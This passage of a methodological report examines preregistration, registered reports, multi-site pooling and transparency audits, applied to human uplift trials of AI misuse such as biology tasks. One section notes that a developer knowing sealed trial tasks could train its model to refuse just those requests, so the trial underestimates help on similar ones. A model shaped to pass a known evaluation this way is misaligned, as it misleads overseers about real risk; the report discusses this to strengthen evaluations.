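| Studies with a power calculation (van den Akker and colleagues) | 55% | 23% |
| Median sample size (van den Akker and colleagues) | 216 | 116 |

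Preregistration may still reduce bias, even though the two groups had equal shares of positive results. The 99% interval for the rate among preregistered studies runs from about 55% to 79%. Two earlier comparisons that included registered reports found lower rates with registration (64% against 79%, and 48% against 66%). Van den Akker and colleagues also had to count results differently in the two groups, because only the preregistered studies listed their hypotheses. Journals had also already selected all 386 studies for publication, and ordinary preregistration does not prevent that selection.

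Registered reports also score well on quality. The Center for Open Science's *Initial evidence that Registered Reports are associated with greater research rigor* (2021) describes a study in which 353 researchers rated 29 registered reports and 57 ordinary articles on 19 criteria. They rated eight criteria, including the rigour of the method, before reading the results, so an exciting finding could not influence those scores. Registered reports averaged higher on all 19, by a wide margin for rigour and overall quality but only slightly for novelty. Half of the ordinary articles had the same lead authors as the registered reports, so the difference is less likely to come entirely from careful researchers preferring the format. However, the Center promotes registered reports, and researchers who used both formats may have saved their best-designed projects for registered reports.

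None of these comparisons was randomized. Researchers choose whether to preregister, and those who do may be more conscientious or surer of their ideas. Random assignment is difficult because a team assigned to a registered report must delay its study for review, and many teams would refuse or drop out. *NSF Science of Science Proposal* (Nosek and colleagues, 2022) planned a randomized trial with journals' help and won a US government grant for it. The grant now supports the Center for Open Science's *The Registered Revisions Project*, in which journals run randomized trials of a narrower policy. Under this policy, when reviewers ask for more data, the journal can commit to publishing based on the authors' plan for collecting them. SIPS's *Characterizing Research on the Uptake, Impacts, and Process of Registered Reports* (2026), a review presented at a psychology conference in June 2026,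 still described the evidence on registered reports as limited.

The best argument for fixing an analysis in advance is still the simulation by Simmons and colleagues, in which flexible choices raised the false-positive rate from 5% to 61%. But researchers get the lower rate only if they follow their plans.

### Departures from the plan

Researchers often depart from their preregistered plans. Claesen and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing Dream to Reality*, checked 27 preregistered studies in a leading psychology journal and found only two with no departures. Of the other 25, one disclosed every departure and nine disclosed none. The departures mostly concerned sample size, exclusions and statistical analysis, which preregistration is supposed to settle.

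A larger audit, *Selective Hypothesis Reporting in Psychology*, compared 459 preregistered studies with the resulting articles. In 52% of the studies the researchers had left out at least one planned hypothesis, and in 57% they had added at least one. The added hypotheses were not clearly more likely to be significant, so many of these changes may reflect carelessness or an editor's request rather than a search for good results. Readers can't tell why a hypothesis was added or dropped unless the researchers explain it.

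Some departures improve a study. If the chatbot in the invented trial were offline for two days, extending the deadline would be better than following the plan. A departure is easier to trust if the researchers could not have known how it would affect the result, and if they report it. For instance, Active Site lowered its threshold for virus production while its analysts were still blind. Van den Akker and colleagues changed their main analysis after registering it, but they also published the planned version, which gave nearly the same answer.

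In 2023 researchers reported a preregistered finding, based on eight experiments with 2,462 participants, that thinking about God made people readier to accept recommendations from AI. Another team repeated the experiments that could run online, with 4,143 participants instead of 1,531. Correlations that had been between about 0.11 and 0.19 mostly fell to between 0.002 and 0.03. *Preregistration Is No Panacea* argues that the original plans were too brief to constrain the analysis, and estimates the average power of the experiments at about 9%. Eight experiments with that much power would produce fewer than one significant result on average, so a run of successes suggests selection or flexible analysis, although an estimate of power from so few results is uncertain.

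The original researchers replied that public attitudes to AI might have changed since their study, or that the replication team's prompts about God might have been less effective. Attitudes to AI do change quickly, but the researchers offered this explanation only after the replication had failed.

### A retracted success story

In November 2023, *High Replicability of Newly-Discovered Social-Behavioral Findings Is Achievable* (Protzko, Krosnick and colleagues) presented what seemed to be direct evidence that the reforms work. Four laboratories had tested 16 new findings with large samples, preregistration and open methods, then repeated one another's studies. According to Spiegeloog's *Shall we do it Again?* (2024), 86% of the repeats were significant in the expected direction, and the effects averaged 97% of their original size. Protzko and colleagues concluded that the high replication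 rate justified confidence in "rigor enhancing methods".

The design could not support that conclusion, because it included no findings produced without those methods. The critics Joe Bak-Coleman and Berna Devezer also objected that the team counted any significant repeat in the right direction as a success, even if its effect was a very different size from the original. When success meant that the repeat fell within the original's confidence interval, the rate was 71%. The team had registered how it would analyse the individual repeats, but not the analysis behind the article's main claim.

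The journal, *Nature Human Behaviour*, investigated for more than seven months and retracted the article in September 2024. The retraction notice, which Jessica Hullman (2024) quotes in *Well, today we find our heroes flying along smoothly…*, cites false statements that the analyses were preregistered, measures and analyses that the team chose with knowledge of the data, and incomplete reporting. The executive director of the Center for Open Science, one of the best-known advocates of preregistration, was a coauthor of the article.

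Hullman, a computer scientist who served as a reviewer in the investigation, also found preregistrations for only a handful of the pilot studies, although the article described its rigorous practices as covering the whole process of discovery. If the laboratories had carried forward only the effects that looked strong in pilots, most of them would probably replicate whatever other practices the laboratories used. Two reviewers had complained before publication about missing details on the pilots.

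The retraction removed some evidence for the reforms but is not evidence against them. It also showed that experts can overlook a missing preregistration when an article says there is one. So a developer's claim to have preregistered an uplift trial is weak evidence until someone outside the company has checked which analyses the plan covers.

Some funders go further and have independent evaluators, rather than the researchers, do the analysis. According to *Preregistration Is No Panacea*, the Education Endowment Foundation in Britain and a similar body in the United States pay such evaluators to test teaching methods under a fixed plan and require them to report every result. The average effect is only 0.06 standard deviations, even though these bodies choose methods that already have some supporting evidence. This may be partly because the trials take place in ordinary schools, where a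 method may work less well than in a small study run by its inventors. An independent evaluator would be especially useful for trials by AI developers, which have a commercial interest in the result.

### Good plans for poor measurements

A preregistered plan can commit a team to measuring the wrong thing, such as how fluent the prose is instead of whether the procedure works. *Psychology needs to get tired of winning* argues more broadly that psychology would not necessarily build cumulative knowledge even if all its findings were replicable.

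In *Here are some ways of making your study replicable*, Gelman ranks preregistration last, alongside larger samples. A reader replied that two of the higher-ranked steps, collecting more observations from each person and choosing a more responsive group, give researchers extra freedom unless they commit to their choices beforehand. Gelman agreed that good design alone leaves a study open to flexible analysis. He thinks preregistration makes it harder to get impressive results from a bad study, which gives researchers less reason to run one.

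Registered reports answer the objection better than preregistration alone, because reviewers see the planned measures while the team can still improve them. But reviewers can only judge whether a measure looks sensible. To find out whether high-scoring laboratory plans work, someone would have to carry out a sample of them with harmless materials. The team could include that step in its protocol.

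### Models that change faster than the review

Human trials take months, but Vaccaro and colleagues point out that leading models advance from week to week. Ordinary preregistration adds little delay because nobody has to approve the plan. A registered report adds more because the plan must pass stage 1 review before the trial begins. If stage 1 took four months and the trial three, the team would be reporting on a model at least seven months old. Cardiff University's *Registered Reports* gives a user rating of 4.8 for the speed of registered reports at the journal *Royal Society Open Science*, but the rating comes from 50 responses and measures satisfaction rather than days. A developer that plans to release a model next month would probably be less willing to wait than those users.

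Scheduled review removes some of the waiting. Peer Community in Registered Reports, a platform that reviews plans independently of journals, lets researchers send a short summary first. An editor books reviewers for a date some weeks ahead, and the researchers write the full plan in the meantime. This suits developers, who usually know roughly when a model will be ready. It doesn't shorten the trial, though, and the team may still lose weeks if the reviewers ask for a new design.

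A rolling protocol could save more time, because reviewers would approve the task, grading, sample size, tests and smallest effect of concern once, and the team would reuse them for each new model. The protocol would not name the model, but it would state the rule for choosing one, such as "every model the developer intends to release this year". Without that rule, a team could test several models and publish the result it preferred. Vaccaro similarly recommends that researchers comparing AI systems list all the models in advance and report on every one.

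Testing more models raises the chance of a false alarm. If a team tested 12 models that gave no uplift, each at the 0.05 threshold, it would have a 46% chance of at least one significant result. The team could repeat any trial with a significant result and treat the uplift as confirmed only if the repeat was also significant. The chance of a confirmed false alarm among the 12 models would then be about 3%, while the power to confirm a real uplift would fall from 95% to 90%. The developer should keep its safeguards in place during the repeat, in case the uplift is real.

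Tasks also go out of date. Once a model can write a nearly perfect laboratory plan unaided, everyone who uses it will score close to 100, and the trial will no longer distinguish one model from the next. Vaccaro's template lets researchers plan for this with conditional rules, such as switching to harder questions if accuracy in a pilot exceeds 90%. A rolling protocol could include harder tasks that reviewers have already approved. It would also need a new control group for each round, because search engines and other ordinary tools keep improving.

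To save time, Vaccaro and colleagues propose predicting uplift from a model's benchmark scores and running human trials only as spot checks or when the prediction crosses a threshold. There are too few published uplift ratios to fit a formula for this prediction, and they come from different tasks. A rolling protocol would gradually supply the missing data by measuring the uplift from many models on comparable tasks.

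### Plans that are too sensitive to publish

Publishing the plan for a misuse trial could help people who want to make a weapon, because the list of tasks may reveal which steps experts consider hardest. A developer that knew the tasks could also train its model to refuse those particular requests, and the trial would then underestimate how much help the model gives with similar ones.

However, most of the details that prevent flexible analysis, such as the sample size, exclusions, tests and smallest effect of concern, would be no use to an attacker. A team could publish these and seal only the tasks and the grading guide. It could also prove that it had not altered the sealed part by publishing a hash of it before the trial. A hash function turns any document into a short string of characters, and changing a single word produces a different string, so an auditor who later reads the document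 can confirm that it is the original. A team could still publish 20 strings for 20 different plans and reveal only the one that fits its results, so somebody has to track how many strings each team publishes.

Vaccaro and colleagues want government AI institutes, such as those in the United States and Britain, to store study plans in repositories with restricted access and arrange an independent review of the methods before data collection begins. They also suggest that funders require grant recipients to preregister their studies and deposit their data in secure repositories.

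This would be the first stage of a registered report, with reviewers allowed to see dangerous details. It could catch small samples, poor measurements and vague plans, which a sealed document alone would not prevent. It would not ensure publication, because an institute, unlike a journal, does not commit to publishing the results. The institute could partly make up for this by comparing each finished trial with its plan and publishing a short statement of whether the team followed the plan and whether the uplift exceeded the registered limit.

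The proposal also depends on the institutes having enough specialists to review plans quickly and enough independence to criticise the companies they rely on for access to unreleased models. Grant conditions would bind academics but not developers that pay for their own trials, so registration would remain voluntary for those developers unless a law required it. An institute that runs its own uplift trials would need another body to hold and check its plans.

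## Multi-site and pooled studies

If a team can recruit only 30 people, five such teams might follow the same protocol and analyse their results together, for a total sample of 150. Psychologists call this a multi-site study and have used it to retest dozens of published findings.

### How laboratories share one experiment

In *A Multisite Preregistered Paradigmatic Test of the Ego-Depletion Effect*, Vohs, Schmeichel and colleagues (2021) coordinated 36 laboratories to test ego depletion, the theory that people who have just used self-control on one task have less of it for the next. Specialists proposed tasks, and the laboratories rated how well each would work and how easily they could run it. The organisers turned the best-rated tasks into three protocols and asked the laboratories to rank them. All but two laboratories ranked one of the same two protocols first, so the organisers dropped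 the third protocol and gave the remaining two laboratories their second choice. The organisers registered the hypotheses, exclusion rules and analyses centrally, and trained the experimenters with videos and online meetings.

Each laboratory then recruited local people and randomly assigned them to a hard or an easy first task. Every site needs both arms, because if one university ran only the hard task and another only the easy one, researchers could not separate the effect of the task from differences between their students. The laboratories sent their results to a data handler, who merged the files and disguised the outcome columns. Analysts from an advisory board ran the registered tests before the lead researchers saw any data.

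FORRT recommends registering each laboratory's part of the study as well as the joint analysis. Otherwise a laboratory could stop recruiting when its own result looked good, or the organisers could find a reason to drop a laboratory whose result they disliked. There is no standard method for choosing the sample size, because the size needed depends on whether the researchers mainly want to estimate the average effect or the differences between sites.

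### What the joint projects found

*Many Labs 2* repeated 28 published findings with 15,305 people in 125 samples from 36 countries and territories. It tested each finding in about half of the samples, which provided enough people to detect effects well below d = 0.1. Fifteen of the findings (54%) replicated, and the median effect fell from d = 0.60 in the original studies to 0.15 in the replications. Nine of the 28 effects were in the opposite direction from the original.

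The project also measured how much the true effect of each finding varied from one sample to another. The standard deviation of this variation was above 0.20 for only one finding and around 0.10 for eight others. Effects differed little between online and laboratory participants, or between people in rich Western countries and people elsewhere. Unnoticed differences in place or population are therefore a less likely explanation for failed replications of findings like these.

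Ego depletion had looked like a solid effect, with an average of d = 0.62 in a 2010 meta-analysis. *A multilab preregistered replication of the ego-depletion effect* (Hagger, Chatzisarantis and colleagues, 2016) reported d = 0.04 from 23 laboratories and 2,141 people, with an interval from −0.07 to 0.15. According to Discover's *the end of ego depletion theory*, the team had judged the original tasks too complex for so many laboratories and used a simpler computer task. Supporters of the theory, including Vohs, objected that this was a poor test of it.

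Vohs and colleagues therefore used tasks that specialists in the theory considered typical, and still found only d = 0.06 (interval −0.02 to 0.14). Estimates from single laboratories ranged from −0.29 to 0.83, but nearly all of that spread was sampling error. Only one laboratory's result would have been significant by itself (d = 0.54, 82 people), which is about what chance would produce among 36 laboratories if there were no effect. A reader who saw only that result would have believed the effect was nine times as large as the joint estimate.

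The result of the joint analysis depended partly on a judgment about whom to exclude. The registered rules excluded 30% of the 3,531 participants, and with everyone included the effect became significant, at d = 0.08. A third project, *A Multilab Replication of the Ego Depletion Effect* (2020), found a significant d = 0.10 using a different pair of tasks and 1,775 people in 12 laboratories. Whether the effect is exactly zero is therefore debatable, but all three estimates are less than a fifth of 0.62.

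Sharing a protocol also did not make the treatment equally strong for every participant. In the test by Vohs and colleagues, people in the hard condition rated their first task as more effortful by d = 0.46 under one protocol and d = 3.09 under the other. A joint uplift trial would have a similar problem if people at one site used the chatbot all day and people at another barely opened it, so each site should record how much its participants use it.

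Olsson-Collentine, Wicherts and van Assen (2020), in *Heterogeneity in direct replications in psychology and its association with effect size*, examined 68 effects from 13 multi-site projects. The variation between sites was not significant for 71% of the effects, but the projects had on average only 43% power to detect small variation, so some of it probably went unnoticed. Effects near zero hardly varied between sites, and larger effects tended to vary more. If that pattern holds for AI studies, sites would differ most on the tasks where a chatbot helps most, which are also the tasks that worry safety researchers.

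### A permanent network

Most of these projects assembled their laboratories from scratch, but the Psychological Science Accelerator is a permanent network that provides laboratories for one study after another. Moshontz, Campbell and colleagues (2018), in *The Psychological Science Accelerator*, counted 346 member laboratories in 53 countries less than a year after the network began. Researchers propose a study, ten reviewers assess it, and committees help to revise the methods, match the study to laboratories, translate the materials and obtain ethical approval at each site. The network requires preregistration and checks recordings of the rehearsed procedure before a laboratory may begin.

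The Psychological Science Accelerator can recruit on a scale that no ordinary laboratory could manage. Its newsletter *2025-September* (2025) reported more than 18,000 participants in 38 countries for a study of how people favour their own group, with recruitment due to end that October. But the process is slow. Eftekhari (2026) reported in a later issue, *2026-July*, that the team was still writing the manuscript. If a chatbot were tested on that schedule, a newer version would probably be released before anyone read the results.

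Moshontz and colleagues also explain that the network mostly avoids studies that need expensive or uncommon equipment. Experiments on persuasion by chatbots would qualify, since participants need only a computer, but experiments that involve growing cells for eight weeks would not. None of the ten projects in the July 2026 newsletter has a title that mentions AI.

### When more sites help

Statisticians describe the result at each site as a sum of three parts:

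estimate at one site = average effect across sites + site difference + sampling error

A site difference is how far the true effect at one site lies from the average across sites, perhaps because the site's participants are more skilled or its supervisors stricter. Site differences have a standard deviation of τ (tau). The sampling error at a site has a standard deviation of σ, which is that site's standard error. Recruiting more people at a site reduces σ but does not change the site difference. Averaging over k equally large sites reduces the error from both sources, and the standard error of the average is √((τ² + σ²)/k).

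Suppose a research group can afford 150 participants, half with a chatbot and half without. It could test them all at one site, or 30 at each of five sites. At a single site, the sampling error σ is √(2/75), or 0.16. With five sites, each has 15 people per arm and a σ of √(2/15), or 0.37, but averaging over the sites brings the sampling error back to 0.16. The table shows what happens when the sites also differ.

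| Standard deviation between sites (τ) | Standard error, 150 people at one site | Standard error, 30 people at each of five sites | How often the single site's 95% interval contains the average across sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 95% |
| 0.1 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 91% |
| 0.2 | 0.26 | 0.19 | 78% |
| 0.3 | 0.34 | 0.21 | 65% |

Spreading participants across sites does not improve precision if the sites do not differ, but it helps a great deal if τ is 0.2. In that case, a single site with an unlimited number of participants would still have a standard error of 0.20, slightly worse than 150 people spread over five sites. A team that tested all 150 people at one site could not detect this problem in its own data. It would calculate a standard error of 0.16 whatever τ was, and its interval would be too narrow for any claim about people elsewhere.

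Most of the findings in *Many Labs 2* fall in the first two rows of the table, where the gain is small. Nobody knows which row applies to uplift trials, but a τ of 0.2 or more seems plausible for laboratory trials because they depend far more on equipment, supervision and local skill than questionnaires do.

Five small sites give a poor estimate of how much sites differ. With 30 people at each site and a τ of 0.2, the usual test for variation between sites would detect the variation only about 12% of the time. Even if the sites were identical, the highest and lowest of the five estimates would typically be about 0.85 apart, so a striking result at one site would be weak evidence that it differs from the others. Estimating τ from five results also widens the interval. If the sites do not differ, the joint analysis gives an interval of roughly the average plus or minus 0.45, compared with plus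 or minus 0.32 for the single site.

Adding sites does not correct a mistake that all of them share, such as a grading guide that gives higher scores for fluent writing. Their agreement will make the result look more reliable than it is.

The average may also be the wrong number for a safety decision. Suppose the average uplift is d = 0.3, the between-site standard deviation (τ) is 0.2, and the smallest effect of concern is 0.5. The average is below 0.5, but the true uplift would be above it at about 16% of sites. An attacker needs only one place where the conditions are right, so the developer should ask why those sites differ before treating the average as reassuring.

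### What a joint trial of AI misuse would take

RAND, Los Alamos, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Amazon, Active Site, and Zhang and colleagues ran separate misuse trials. None was a multi-site trial, in which independent laboratories follow one protocol and pool their results. METR's experiments with programmers and Hackenburg's with persuaders were also the work of single teams. Paskov and colleagues attribute the lack of shared methods to poor coordination, with each organisation solving the same problems privately and seldom learning from the others. They want governments and charities to fund work that no single organisation has much reason to pay for.

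The most obvious obstacle is the amount of time, equipment and staff required. The two main tasks in the ego depletion test took at most 35 minutes, and a psychology department can recruit a hundred students for that long. Active Site asked each of 153 people for up to 156 hours in its single-site trial, or nearly 24,000 hours in total. Dividing those people among five cities would take just as many hours and require five equipped laboratories, each with its own supervisors.

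Every site would also need its own safety review, even for harmless materials, and each would hold a copy of tasks that might interest an attacker. The Accelerator expects teams to publish their materials and data, which would be hard to do here. Paskov and colleagues suggest tiered access, with a public account of the methods and a restricted one for approved readers. A consortium could also give each site only the part of the protocol it needs, although staff who do not know the whole design are less likely to notice a flaw in it.

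A joint trial can make it easier to recruit enough experts but harder to grade their work consistently. Few cities have 150 biologists willing to spend two days on a misuse study, while five cities might have 30 each. But graders are scarce too, and five local panels could apply different standards. One central panel that does not know which site or arm a plan came from would remove that difference, but the results would take longer.

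Control groups vary between studies. Paskov and colleagues heard of studies that allowed only basic internet search and of others that gave the control group human experts or other software. Suppose that at each of two sites, 40% of people with a chatbot succeed. If 20% of the control group succeed with a search engine at one site, and 30% succeed with an expert's help at the other, the uplift ratios are 2 and about 1.3. The chatbot was equally useful at both sites, so pooling the ratios would record a site difference that the researchers had created by giving the control groups different resources.

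Interviewees suggested standard sets of permitted tools for common situations. They also described ways to prevent or detect AI use by control participants, such as lending them restricted laptops, blocking sites on the network, and letting people admit to cheating at the end without penalty. All sites would need the same measures, because if a fifth of the control group at one site secretly used the chatbot and benefited as much as everyone else, the measured difference there would shrink by a fifth.

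The model may also change during a multi-site study. One interviewee noticed that a chatbot had begun refusing requests it used to accept, although its name had not changed. If all sites are running when such an update happens, the comparison between arms remains fair, but it measures the effect of a changing system. If the sites run one after another, a lower result at the last site could be due to the model or to the site, and a changed model is already a convenient excuse for conflicting results.

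Running all sites at once conflicts with good practice in psychology. FORRT suggests that multi-site teams consider running their sites in sequence, so that later laboratories can learn from earlier ones. It quotes a critic who asked whether 39 people doing something for the first time would do it better than one person doing it 39 times. For AI trials, it would be safer to rehearse in sequence with a few volunteers and then run the real trial at every site at once.

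### Shared tasks and fixed models

Organisations that cannot run a trial together could still make their separate trials comparable by using the same tasks and grading guides, so that a difference between their results could not come from the test itself. Interviewees told Paskov and colleagues that a library of standard tasks would bring "huge economies of scale", since each member of a consortium could contribute a few tasks and use all of them. Scoring each step of a long task separately would make the library more informative.

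Paskov and colleagues warn that a standard library could lead researchers to settle on what is easy to measure instead of what matters. The 2016 project left out the original ego depletion tasks for a similar reason. A library also becomes less useful if its tasks leak, because developers could train models on them and participants could look up the answers. Its maintainers would have to hold some tasks back and replace the rest regularly.

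Fixing the model version is simpler. The developer promises to keep one version unchanged for the length of the study, labels it clearly and, if the model is sensitive, gives researchers access through a secure system. This costs the developer little compared with a trial. If the developer keeps the version available afterwards, other teams can repeat the work. Fixing the version does not hold users' skill or the control group's search engine constant, and it depends on the cooperation of the company whose product is being tested.

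### A control arm that stays open

Medical researchers sometimes keep one trial running for years and add new treatments to it as they appear. Researchers running an uplift trial could add new models in the same way. Testing four models in separate trials with 75 people per arm takes 600 people, while testing all four against one shared control group takes 375.

Models are rarely released at the same time, however. If people in the control group succeed 20% of the time in January and 30% in December because search engines have improved, comparing December's model with January's controls would exaggerate the model's uplift. Researchers must therefore keep recruiting controls and should compare each model only with controls who took part in the same period. Testing four models takes 450 people if they are tested in pairs and each pair shares a control group. If each model is released alone,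 the trial needs as many participants as separate trials would, although the team still avoids designing a new trial and training new staff.

Sharing a control group also makes errors correlated across comparisons. If the 75 controls happen to be unusually weak, all four models will look dangerous, and readers may mistake this for four independent warnings. It may also become hard to recruit people who will work without AI, as METR found with its programmers. The trial could then keep an older model as a second comparison to measure how much risk each new release adds.

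### Agreeing to pool before the results are known

Several teams can also run their own trials and commit in advance to combining them. They agree on a primary outcome, a control condition and an analysis, and they register the list of trials to be included. With 25 people per arm, one trial can reliably detect only effects of d = 0.8 or larger, but three such trials of the same model could together detect effects of about 0.46. Because the teams commit before anyone knows the results, they cannot quietly leave out a trial with disappointing results. To ensure that they keep this commitment, each team should send its data directly to an independent handler, as the ego depletion laboratories did.

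*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists what teams would have to report: averages, standard deviations and group sizes for each arm, exact p-values, and ideally each participant's data. This would be a clear improvement, since several published misuse evaluations give no figures for their outcome. The guidelines also set a p-value threshold of 0.005 for new claims about the effects of AI. At 80% power, this requires about 70% more participants than the usual threshold, which is another reason to pool. The stricter threshold would be a poor rule for misuse warnings, though, because small trials would miss even more real dangers.

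Pooling works best when the trials measure the same effect. If three developers each test their own model and the true uplifts are 0, 0 and 0.9, the average of 0.3 hides the dangerous model. The developers would do better to have all three sites test all three models and report a separate result for each model. That requires competitors to give one another's testers access to unreleased systems, so a government institute might have to run the sites or hold the models.

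### Bayesian pooling

Ordinary pooling gives one average effect across sites. A Bayesian model can also estimate the effect at each site by combining that site's data with the results from the others. It moves extreme estimates toward the average, especially when the site is small or the sites seem to differ little. The weight on a site's own result is τ²/(τ² + σ²), where τ² is the variance in true effects between sites and σ² is the sampling variance of that site's estimate.

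A site with 30 people might observe an uplift of 0.8 when the average across sites is 0.3. If the standard deviation of true effects between sites (τ) is 0.2, the site's own result gets a weight of 0.23, and the estimate for that site falls to about 0.42. This is usually more accurate than the raw figure, for the same reason that the laboratory result of d = 0.54 was a misleading estimate of ego depletion. If τ is 0.5, the weight rises to 0.65 and the estimate is 0.63. If the smallest effect of concern is 0.5, the first estimate falls below it and the second above it, so the decision depends on τ, and five small sites don't provide enough data to tell which value is right.

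Assumptions about the average effect matter too. In their Bayesian analysis, Vohs and colleagues assumed that any ego depletion effect would be around 0.30, roughly halfway between the estimates from the 2010 meta-analysis and the 2016 project. The data were 4.4 times as likely if there was no effect as under that assumption. This is good evidence against an effect of around 0.30, but weaker evidence against a much smaller one. When they assumed that a positive effect existed, they estimated it at 0.08, with an interval from 0.01 to 0.16. That interval could not have included zero, because the model allowed only positive values.

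A safety team that pools this way should choose its assumptions before seeing the data, and publish each site's raw estimate beside the adjusted one. It should also repeat the analysis with a larger τ. If one site then exceeds the limit, the team can test more people there, which costs much less than repeating the whole trial.

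## How often human studies of AI use these remedies

Most studies do not use preregistration, registered reports or joint trials. The best evidence for this comes from audits, in which researchers sample published articles and check whether each one links to a preregistration or data file that they can open. Psychologists have audited their own field twice with nearly the same method, so psychology can serve as a comparison for research on AI.

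### Psychology since the reforms began

Hardwicke, Thibault and colleagues (2021), in *Estimating the Prevalence of Transparency and Reproducibility-Related Research Practices in Psychology (2014–2017)*, randomly sampled 250 psychology articles from those four years. Of the 188 that analysed data, five (3%) mentioned a preregistration. The auditors could open four of the preregistrations. All four were on medical registries and none included an analysis plan, so they did little to limit analytic flexibility. Ten of the 188 articles (5%) claimed to include a replication. The auditors found a later replication of only one of the 183 articles with original data, about three years after publication.

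Two of these auditors later worked on *Prevalence of Transparent Research Practices in Psychology* (Hardwicke, Thibault and colleagues, 2024), which examined 200 articles from 2022 in psychology journals in general and 200 in the 50 journals with the highest impact factors. The team could open a preregistration for 7% of the general sample (interval 2.5% to 12%) and 14% of the prominent one (8.5% to 19%). The rise from 2% to 7% across the field is larger than chance would usually produce, but small after a decade of campaigning. The rate for experiments alone could be higher, since only 58 of the 200 general articles included an experiment.

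More recent counts are higher, though they cover narrower groups. Schulz-Hardt (2025) found that among empirical articles by psychologists at universities in Germany, Austria, Luxembourg and Switzerland, the share with a link to a preregistration rose from 5% in 2020 to 12% in 2023. *Open Science Practices in Five Leading Journals in the Organizational Sciences*, from SIOP, the American society for workplace psychology, cites a rate of 25% in 2023 for research on false memories. Rates evidently differ a great deal between specialties, so a figure for psychology as a whole is a poor guide to any one of them.

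### Experiments with computers and robots

Many human studies of AI appear at computer science conferences instead of in psychology journals. CHI is a leading conference in human-computer interaction, the field that studies how people use computers. *Changes in Research Ethics, Openness, and Transparency in Empirical Studies* (Salehzadeh Niksirat, Goswami and colleagues, 2023) randomly sampled 118 CHI papers from 2017 and 127 from 2022. None of the 2017 papers had a preregistration, and seven of the 2022 papers did (6%, interval about 3% to 11%).

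The low rate partly reflects the kind of work CHI publishes. Only 27 of the 2022 papers set out to test hypotheses, and 49 were purely qualitative. But even if all seven preregistrations came from the papers that tested hypotheses, about three quarters of those papers had none. Only about 6% of the 78 papers from 2022 with quantitative data explained how the researchers chose their sample size.

| Sample | Articles | Accessible preregistration | Raw data available |
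|---|---|---|---|
| Psychology, 2014–2017 | 188 | 2% | 2% |
| Psychology, 2022 | 200 | 7% | 14% |
| Prominent psychology journals, 2022 | 200 | 14% | 16% |
| CHI, 2017 | 118 | 0% | 1% of papers with quantitative data |
| CHI, 2022 | 127 | 6% | 12% of papers with quantitative data |

CHI in 2022 was therefore close to psychology as a whole, and had started from a similar level five years earlier. Replication is just as rare. Salehzadeh Niksirat and colleagues cite a survey of 891 human-computer interaction studies, only 3% of which tried to replicate an earlier result.

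Experiments with robots have a more basic problem, which is that their samples are small. Leichtmann, Nitsch and Mara (2022), in *Crisis Ahead?*, reviewed nine recent meta-analyses that together covered more than 100 studies of people interacting with robots. Four of the meta-analyses reported median sample sizes, which were 21, 22, 29 and 37 people. In another, on robot-assisted cognitive training, about three quarters of the studies had fewer than 20 people.

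If researchers split 21 people between two arms, they can reliably detect only effects of about d = 1.3 or more. Testing everyone under both conditions lowers this to about 0.64, assuming a person's two scores correlate at 0.5. Most of the meta-analyses found small to moderate effects, so many of these experiments would have missed a real effect of typical size. Several meta-analysts also had to drop studies because the original papers left out averages, variances or other basic figures. The meta-analyses cover only topics that somebody chose to pool, so they are not a random sample of robot research, but the same faults appeared across quite different topics.

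Robotics researchers seldom share their data either. *A Systematic Review on Reproducibility in Child-Robot Interaction* (2023) found full data for about 8% of papers and partial data for another 4%.

### Collins's complaint about human-AI research

Jason Collins, who works on using AI to improve financial decisions, has read hundreds of experiments on how people work with AI. *Why I don't trust most human-AI interaction experimental research* (Collins, 2025) describes a field that carried on as though the replication crisis had never happened, with weak theory, small samples, flexible analysis and hardly any preregistration. Fewer than 10% of the papers he read came with open data. When he emailed researchers to ask for their materials, about 20% replied helpfully within a day. Most of those worked in economics or business schools, while computer scientists generally did not answer.

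Collins was looking for ideas he could use, so his reading was not a random sample, and he kept no formal count of most of these faults. The CHI audit partly supports him. Its figure of 12% for sharing raw data in 2022 is close to his, and its preregistration figures support him too. But data sharing and preregistration at CHI both rose from almost nothing between 2017 and 2022, which does not support his remark that he could see no trend in the right direction. Collins also describes preregistration and open data as becoming common in psychology, but psychology's actual record is closer to that of human-computer interaction than his description suggests.

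Collins does not expect a replication crisis in this field, because many experiments use purpose-built software or models that other teams cannot easily rebuild. He expects practitioners to filter the findings instead, since companies test design ideas on their own users and drop the ones that fail. That may work for a feature meant to help people trust an AI adviser, but it cannot work for misuse, because ordinary use won't show a company whether its chatbot helps novices make a virus unless there is a disaster. If nobody repeats a misleading misuse trial, its errors may go uncorrected.

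### Interviews about sixteen uplift studies

The closest thing to a survey of uplift research is a set of interviews by Paskov and colleagues, who approached 53 people in July and August 2025 and interviewed 16. (They give the participation rate as 32%, but 16 of 53 is 30%.) They found people partly by asking each expert to suggest others. Six interviewees worked at universities, seven at independent research institutions, and one each at an AI company, in government and elsewhere. The developers who run many of the misuse trials were almost absent, despite repeated invitations.

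The interviewees discussed 16 studies. Nine were published, four were under review, and three were not expected to be published, for commercial or security reasons. All but one were randomized trials that compared people with and without a language model. Samples ranged from under 20 people to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110, and three studies had more than 1,000.

The median sample of 110 people is much larger than in robot research, but studies of that size can still miss smaller effects. With 55 people in each of two arms, the smallest effect a study can reliably detect is about d = 0.54, or a rise in the success rate from 20% to about 45%. If 5% of people succeed without AI, the rate with AI would have to reach about 22%, more than a fourfold uplift.

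Paskov and colleagues sorted the problems practitioners described by the kind of conclusion each one threatens. They used three categories, which were construct validity (whether the task measures what it should), internal validity (whether AI caused the difference) and external validity (whether the result holds for other people and settings). The scheme they borrowed has a fourth category, statistical conclusion validity, which covers low power, noisy measurement and flexible analysis. They left it out because the practitioners' problems concerned defining, identifying and generalising causal effects "rather than statistical estimation".

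The omission is some evidence about what worries people who run these studies. They talked about chatbots that changed partway through a study, control groups that secretly used AI, and tasks too artificial to matter. Any of these can ruin even a study with thousands of participants, so putting them first is reasonable.

Paskov and colleagues asked researchers about their difficulties but did not check protocols or recalculate results. If an interviewee did not mention statistics, that is not evidence that their study had enough power or an analysis fixed in advance. A researcher notices when a chatbot starts refusing requests, but an estimate from too small a sample doesn't look wrong. Interviewees could have left statistics out of an hour's conversation whether they had planned their sample size carefully or never thought about it.

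Paskov and colleagues group the solutions that practitioners proposed into nine classes, and again none is preregistration, registered reports or larger samples. One interviewee suggested recording in advance what each result would imply for the real world, which is close to preregistration. Another class, analysis after the fact, includes looking for groups of users whom AI helped more and reweighting the data to correct for dropouts. Both can be useful, but without a plan they also allow the kind of flexibility that misled psychologists.

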